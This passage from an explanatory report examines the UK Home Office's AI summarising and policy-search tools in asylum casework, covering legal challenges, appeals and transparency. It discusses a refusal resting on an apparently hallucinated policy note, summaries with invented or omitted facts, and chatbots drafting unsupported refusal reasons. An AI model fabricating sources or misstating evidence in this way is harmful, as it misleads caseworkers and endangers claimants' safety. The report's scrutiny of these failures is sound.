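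When asked about the missing note, the Home Office first pointed to an archive that did not contain it. It later produced a different document, an unpublished internal note it had not disclosed during the proceedings. That note recorded that child marriage was widespread and that Moroccan law did not explicitly criminalise rape within marriage. It contained no finding that a woman fleeing a violent husband or a forced marriage would usually be safe in Morocco.

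The refusal therefore relied on an apparently nonexistent source for a point on which a real Home Office document was much less reassuring. In the invented example, a faulty answer about police protection similarly makes return seem safe and leads to a refusal. The woman might still have been refused asylum if the caseworker had used the real document. The Upper Tribunal was still considering her appeal in July.

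The false reference also seems to have gone uncorrected for a long time. According to the Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use (accessible)* (2026), the main users of country policy notes are caseworkers and the presenting officers who defend decisions. A case normally goes through the First-tier Tribunal before it reaches the Upper Tribunal, so at least one other official probably had reason to open the note before the judge looked for it.

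The judge raised the possibility that AI had been used, but the Open Rights Group stated as fact in a social media post that AI "hallucinated a document that led to an asylum application being denied". That may be true, but the Home Office has neither confirmed nor denied it. Its spokesperson did not address the judge's remarks about AI and said that officials assess each application individually using the latest evidence.

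The judgment in the Moroccan case is hard to find. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of British cases with false citations that AI produced or may have produced. Lee's (2026) *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* also mentions an incident reported by *The Guardian*, probably the Moroccan case, whose judgment he had not yet located. The judgment might show when the caseworker wrote the refusal. Press accounts do not give that date, which would help to establish which AI tool the caseworker used, if any.

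ACS is a very unlikely source of the error because it summarises interviews, not country policy. It also went live only in late April 2026, which leaves too little time for a refusal, a first appeal and a hearing in the Upper Tribunal by July. APS is a possible source because it answers questions about country policy. But asylum appeals often take a year or more, so the caseworker may well have written the letter before all caseworkers got access to APS in July 2025. In that case, a general chatbot or a human mistake becomes more likely, unless the caseworker was one of the 50 who tested APS in late 2024.

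Caseworkers had access to general chatbots, and the borders inspector found evidence that some had misused Copilot and ChatGPT. The inspector's report does not connect this misuse to the Moroccan refusal.

This misuse could affect a claim more directly than a faulty summary. A caseworker who asks a chatbot to draft a refusal may get persuasive reasons for a conclusion the evidence does not support, and unchecked references. In an interview, a chatbot might suggest questions based on a wrong assumption about the claim, and the claimant might never get to describe the event that matters most. The transcript would then lack that event, so even a caseworker who read it in full would not learn of it.

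## Whether applicants can discover and correct an error

Claimants are best placed to spot a mistake in a summary of their own interview, but the Home Office does not show them the ACS summary or tell them it exists. They can correct the transcript, and most can appeal if the Home Office refuses their claim.

### The interview record and the AI summary

In June 2025 Angela Eagle, then a Home Office minister, told Parliament that claimants learn during the interview that they will receive a copy of the transcript, and that the department invites them to clarify it. The invented claimant could therefore write in if the transcript recorded her second detention as one day instead of eleven, but she would have no chance to correct the same mistake if ACS made it. The Home Office has not explained whether ACS receives clarifications that claimants send after the interview, so her corrections to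 the transcript might not reach the summary.

The department is stricter about summaries that its staff give aloud. Its guidance, *Asylum interviews*, tells interviewers who summarise an answer to do so accurately and to make sure "that the claimant is content with the summary". The comparison is imperfect, since caseworkers do not have to show claimants their private notes. But a caseworker who did not conduct the interview may learn the whole story from the ACS summary, and would rarely learn it from a colleague's notes.

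The same guidance requires interviewers to let claimants explain any contradictions in their account, and warns that a refusal on credibility grounds may be flawed if the interviewer did not ask about them. Any contradiction that ACS introduces, such as a wrong date for the beating, appears only after the interview, so the interviewer cannot have asked about it. A caseworker who does not check the transcript may then refuse the claim over a contradiction the claimant has never heard about.

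Claimants have some protection against mistakes in the transcript itself. The lawyers who advised ORG believed that the Home Office had begun introducing transcription technology, but Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the department did not use AI software to transcribe asylum interviews.

### What the Home Office tells claimants

Norris was asked how applicants learn that the Home Office uses AI, and how it deals with errors. He replied, "No process and/or tooling details are currently released to asylum claimants", and added that the introduction of AI had not changed this. On errors, he mentioned quality control and feedback mechanisms, none of which involves the claimant. Turley confirmed in August that the department does not specifically tell claimants when it has used AI on their claims, as Illingworth reported.

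The Home Office said it would not tell claimants about its use of ACS, because the tool was "an additional aide" and the caseworker still had to review the full transcript. It gave this reason in a reply to a freedom of information request, quoted in the Open Rights Group's legal opinion. The position is reasonable if caseworkers always read the transcript properly, because they can then catch errors in the summary. But if some rely on the summary instead, the claimants who most need to know that ACS was used are not told.

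Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, takes the opposing view that a claimant who believes an AI system made a mistake must "be able to know that the technology was used". He wrote this in a foreword quoted in the Open Rights Group's *New report*, a press release of 27 October 2026 for a wider study of AI in the immigration system.

### The legal opinion of March 2026

ORG commissioned the opinion from three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. It is legal advice, not a court ruling. The barristers signed it on 22 February 2026, two months before ACS went live, so they had to rely on the pilot and the little the Home Office had published.

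When ORG released the opinion in March, a Home Office spokesperson replied that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and would support trained officials, according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, reposted from *The Independent*. But the barristers had already accepted that caseworkers make the decisions, and that "no issue would arise" over ignored evidence if the caseworker properly considered all the source material.

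Much therefore depends on caseworkers' duty to read everything. The barristers found no clear guidance imposing it, although the freedom of information reply they quoted referred to such a requirement. Norris then stated the duty plainly to Parliament in April. That answers part of the barristers' criticism but does not show that caseworkers comply.

The barristers' argument about procedural fairness depends less on what caseworkers read. They concluded that claimants have a common law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims, to know how it is used, and to receive its output. The Home Office's failure to tell them is therefore "likely to be unlawful". The argument is strongest for ACS because claimants can easily recognise mistakes in their own stories. Among other cases, the barristers cite *Eisai* for comparison, in which the Court of Appeal held in 2008 that the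 body assessing medicines for the National Health Service should have given a drug company a fully working copy of its economic model.

The best reply is that the company needed the model to test the reasoning used against it, whereas an asylum claimant already has the transcript and, after a refusal, the caseworker's reasons. Fairness does not normally entitle people to see every note an official used. But a claimant who sees only the refusal letter cannot correct the summary before the decision, when a correction would be most useful. The barristers contrast ACS with a judge reading a summary of long correspondence before a hearing, where the parties can point out what the summary missed.

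They also warned of a significant risk that errors of fact would invalidate decisions based on the summaries. The usual test comes from *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a 2004 Court of Appeal case. There must be a mistake about an established fact, the claimant must not be responsible for it, and it must have played a material part in the decision. A transcript would make many ACS errors easy to establish, but it would be harder to prove that one affected the decision.

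The pilot's 9% rejection rate, on which the barristers relied, does not make any particular decision unlawful. A summary could contain an invented criminal charge without making the decision unlawful if the caseworker spotted it. The claimant has to find the mistake in the reasons for refusal, or show that the caseworker overlooked something important.

Claimants could use the data protection argument to obtain the summary itself. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and explain why they use it, and gives people the right to see their data and have mistakes corrected. An ACS summary contains a lot of personal data, often including especially sensitive details about religion, politics or sexuality. In the barristers' view, the Home Office breaks these rules if ACS produces an inaccurate summary, if claimants are not told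 that ACS will be used, or if they cannot see the summary and correct it.

The first of these claims may go too far. The law requires reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data, so one bad summary would not necessarily be a breach. The Home Office could also rely on an exemption that restricts most of these rights where using them would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control. The government amended an earlier version of the exemption after ORG and the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, challenged it in court. The barristers could not see how the exemption would apply here, and showing someone a summary of their own words seems unlikely to obstruct immigration control.

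A claimant or their lawyer can make a subject access request, which the Home Office normally has a month to answer. But most claimants do not know the document exists, so they have no reason to ask for it. According to Bot Mutiny, Alsherif told *WIRED* that few migrant organisations or lawyers know about the tools either.

The equality argument is more tentative. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, and other protected groups. Because the Home Office had not published its equality impact assessments, the barristers could not be satisfied that it had met this duty. This falls short of finding a breach, since a department can carry out a proper assessment without publishing it. When an MP asked what steps the department had taken to comply with data protection and equality law, Norris replied that it had completed both kinds of assessment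 before the pilots.

The barristers also cite *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty in its use of facial recognition, because it never took reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The Home Office has a better defence, because it compared outcomes between groups of claimants in its pilots. But the department acknowledged in its evaluation that the ACS pilot was too small to test every characteristic and that monitoring would have to continue. Without published results from that monitoring, outsiders cannot tell whether the department has done enough.

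A related duty requires officials to make reasonable enquiries before they act. The barristers thought this duty applied especially strongly here, and that the Home Office should have assessed both tools' error rates, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and the alternatives to AI. The department's position on ACS has improved since February because it now has results from 203 live summaries, although a 22% failure rate is itself a problem. Its position on APS has weakened because testing has stopped and no error rate is public.

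The barristers did not think that using AI necessarily breached Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prevents the UK from returning people to torture. However, they doubted that an assessment would be rigorous enough if AI made caseworkers likely to miss important facts and there were no adequate safeguards, "including a robust appeals process". Johari (2026) similarly argues on the University of London's Refugee Law Initiative blog that the duty not to return people to danger already imposes procedural requirements on asylum authorities that use AI to build the factual record.

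Open Rights Group said in its press release *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* that the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges". No court is publicly known to have ruled since then on whether either tool is lawful. The July 2026 case of the Moroccan woman concerned a missing policy note, not these arguments.

Claimants do not know when the Home Office has used the tools on their claims. If they appeal, the tribunal decides whether they need protection, and unfair use of AI is not in itself a ground of appeal. To get a ruling on the practice, a claimant or a group such as the Open Rights Group would probably have to bring a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Judges often refuse to hear such a case if the claimant can appeal instead.

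### What an appeal can repair

An appeal can correct an ACS error even if nobody identifies it as one, because the judge hears the case afresh and is not bound by the caseworker's version of the facts. If the refusal letter omits the June detention, the invented claimant's lawyer can point to lines 8 and 9 of the transcript, and if it misstates a country policy note, the lawyer can produce the note. The lawyer does not have to prove that AI caused either error.

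The refusal letter is also the claimant's best chance of discovering a mistake. A sentence such as "you claim that police charged you with unlawful assembly" would look wrong to her immediately. An omission is less obvious, particularly if the letter concludes only that her past treatment was not serious enough to amount to persecution. She may assume that the caseworker considered the beating and dismissed it.

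An appeal is less likely to repair damage to the evidence. If a misleading APS answer leads a caseworker not to ask about the June detention, the claimant may not describe it in detail until months later. The Home Office's representative may then suggest she added it to strengthen her case. Medical evidence may also be harder to obtain by then.

Asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The government proposed a 24-week target, where reasonably practicable, for appeals by people receiving accommodation support and by foreign offenders who were not in detention. *WIRED* reported that the number of appeals has since risen sharply, so waits may now be longer. A claimant wrongly refused because of a one-line error could wait another year to find out whether they will have to leave.

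The public also pays for asylum appeals, which cost around £4,000 each according to a report in *The Times* cited in the legal opinion. If a caseworker's time costs £30 an hour (a rough assumption), the 23 minutes that ACS saved per claim in the pilot are worth £11.50. One extra appeal would then cancel the savings on about 350 claims.

Some applicants cannot use an appeal to correct an error. If the Home Office certifies a claim as clearly unfounded, the claimant has no right of appeal and can only seek judicial review. Others miss the deadline or cannot find a lawyer.

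### How the Immigration and Asylum Bill would change appeals

The government introduced its Immigration and Asylum Bill on 30 June 2026 (Norris, 2026, *Immigration and Asylum Bill*). The Bill passed from the House of Commons to the House of Lords on 18 November. It would create an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority to decide most appeals that now go to the First-tier Tribunal, including asylum appeals.

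Claimants would still have a way to correct an error, but a new body would decide the case. The International Bar Association's *Immigration* reports that the government wants to reduce the backlog of appeals, but that the new body would sit within the Home Office. It also reports concerns about the rule of law. In *The proposed 'Independent Immigration Appeals Authority'* (Cosmopolis, 2026), the barrister Adrian Berry argues that legally qualified people should continue to decide these appeals. Amnesty UK objects that Home Office decisions would lose independent scrutiny by judges, as the Electronic Immigration Network reports in *Amnesty UK warns Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny*.

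The contents list of UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, in the version before the Lords, includes a right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal and a power for the authority to review its own decisions. But the Upper Tribunal generally considers whether the first decision contained a legal mistake. If the authority read the transcript and still misjudged the June detention, the claimant might find the error harder to correct there than at a full rehearing.

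UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026), dated 9 October, records MPs' disagreements over the Bill. At that point, the Bill required the authority to "aim to" be fair and independent, and prevented individuals from seeking judicial review of its decisions. Siân Berry of the Green Party wanted to require the authority to be fair, not just to aim to be, and to restore judicial review. Chris Philp and Matt Vickers, both Conservatives, proposed removing the right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal. The restriction on judicial review covered only the authority's decisions, so it would not stop someone from challenging the Home Office's use of AI.

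Quicker appeals would spare some claimants a year of waiting, but they might also leave less time to obtain an ACS summary through a data request. The barristers counted a robust appeals process among the safeguards that could make the use of AI lawful, so a weaker process would strengthen the legal case against the tools.

### The AI Playbook and the public register

The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, requires departments to make users "aware of the presence of the AI system" so that they can contest its results. It also calls for meaningful human control, regular checks of live tools and openness about where government uses AI.

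According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office has confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles, and it referred to the pilots in its explanation. This makes sense for the pilots, which ended in December 2024, two months before the Playbook was published. But the department rolled out APS five months after publication and ACS more than a year after. In October, ORG found no effort since to bring the tools into line with the Playbook.

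Failing to follow the Playbook is not necessarily unlawful. The Open Rights Group's October report said the legal opinion had found the failure "likely to be unlawful", but the barristers were more cautious in a footnote. They considered it unlikely that the Home Office had a legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole, though they expected courts to use it when judging whether the department had acted reasonably and fairly.

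The Playbook also requires central departments to list algorithmic tools used in decision-making on a public register, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Neither ACS nor APS is on the register, where the Home Office's only entry concerns visitor visas. The Home Office, quoted by Illingworth, says that development of the tools began before the standard became mandatory and that records "are being completed retrospectively". The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered their own summarising tools. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, has found 11 high-risk AI systems across government that are missing from the register, including ACS and APS.

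Claimants would not learn from registration whether the Home Office had used a tool on their case, but their lawyers would know that the tool existed and have a reason to request the summary.

The Home Office has also been slow to publish the impact assessments. In July 2025 it refused to release them because the tools were at an early stage. In April 2026 Mike Tapp, a junior Home Office minister, said the department intended to publish updated equality assessments once ACS was fully operational. ACS went live that month, but Illingworth reported in October that the assessments were still unpublished. Tapp did not commit to publishing the data protection assessments, which ORG has obtained only with passages blacked out.

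### Responses since October 2026

ORG made four recommendations in its October report. By late October, the Home Office had not publicly accepted any of them.

| ORG's recommendation | Latest public position |
|---|---|
| Suspend both tools and take measures to help affected applicants | The Home Office continues to defend their use |
| Commission and publish an independent evaluation and audit of their accuracy in live use | The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, but plans no independent audit |
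| Ask the borders inspector to examine the tools | The inspector has asked ORG for information, but has not announced an inspection |
| Use no AI in asylum decisions without proper consultation and compliance with the law | The Home Office has not announced a consultation |

Suspending the tools would prevent them from causing new errors, but it would not help people who already have decisions. The "mitigation measures" in the first recommendation matter more for them, but ORG's published summary does not specify what these should be. The Home Office could start by telling the claimants concerned that theirs was one of the 45 failed summaries and giving them a copy of it.

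The Home Office has rejected an independent audit for now because, in words Illingworth quotes, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Caseworkers are already using both tools on real claims, so the early stage is a better reason to repeat an audit later than to go without one. The department's own evaluations could still be useful if they include error rates for APS and break down the mistakes in ACS summaries, but it has not said when it will publish them.

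The borders inspector could fill some of these gaps with access to summaries, transcripts and decisions that the Home Office does not publish. The inspector's office sent its request to ORG while choosing topics for 2027, so any findings are probably many months away. An inspection would examine the system as a whole, not reopen individual claims.

According to *WIRED*, the Information Commission, the data regulator, is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell ORG how staff are trained and how they use the tools, and has received ORG's and the Public Law Project's findings. The investigation could force the Home Office to release guidance and training material, but it is not known to cover whether the summaries are accurate or whether claimants should be able to see them.

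OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If that includes the version the tools use, past errors could become harder to prove, because a claimant who later suspected an error could not rerun the transcript through the old model. The stored summary would be the only reliable evidence of what the caseworker was shown, so the claimant's chance of proving the error would depend on how long the Home Office keeps the summary.
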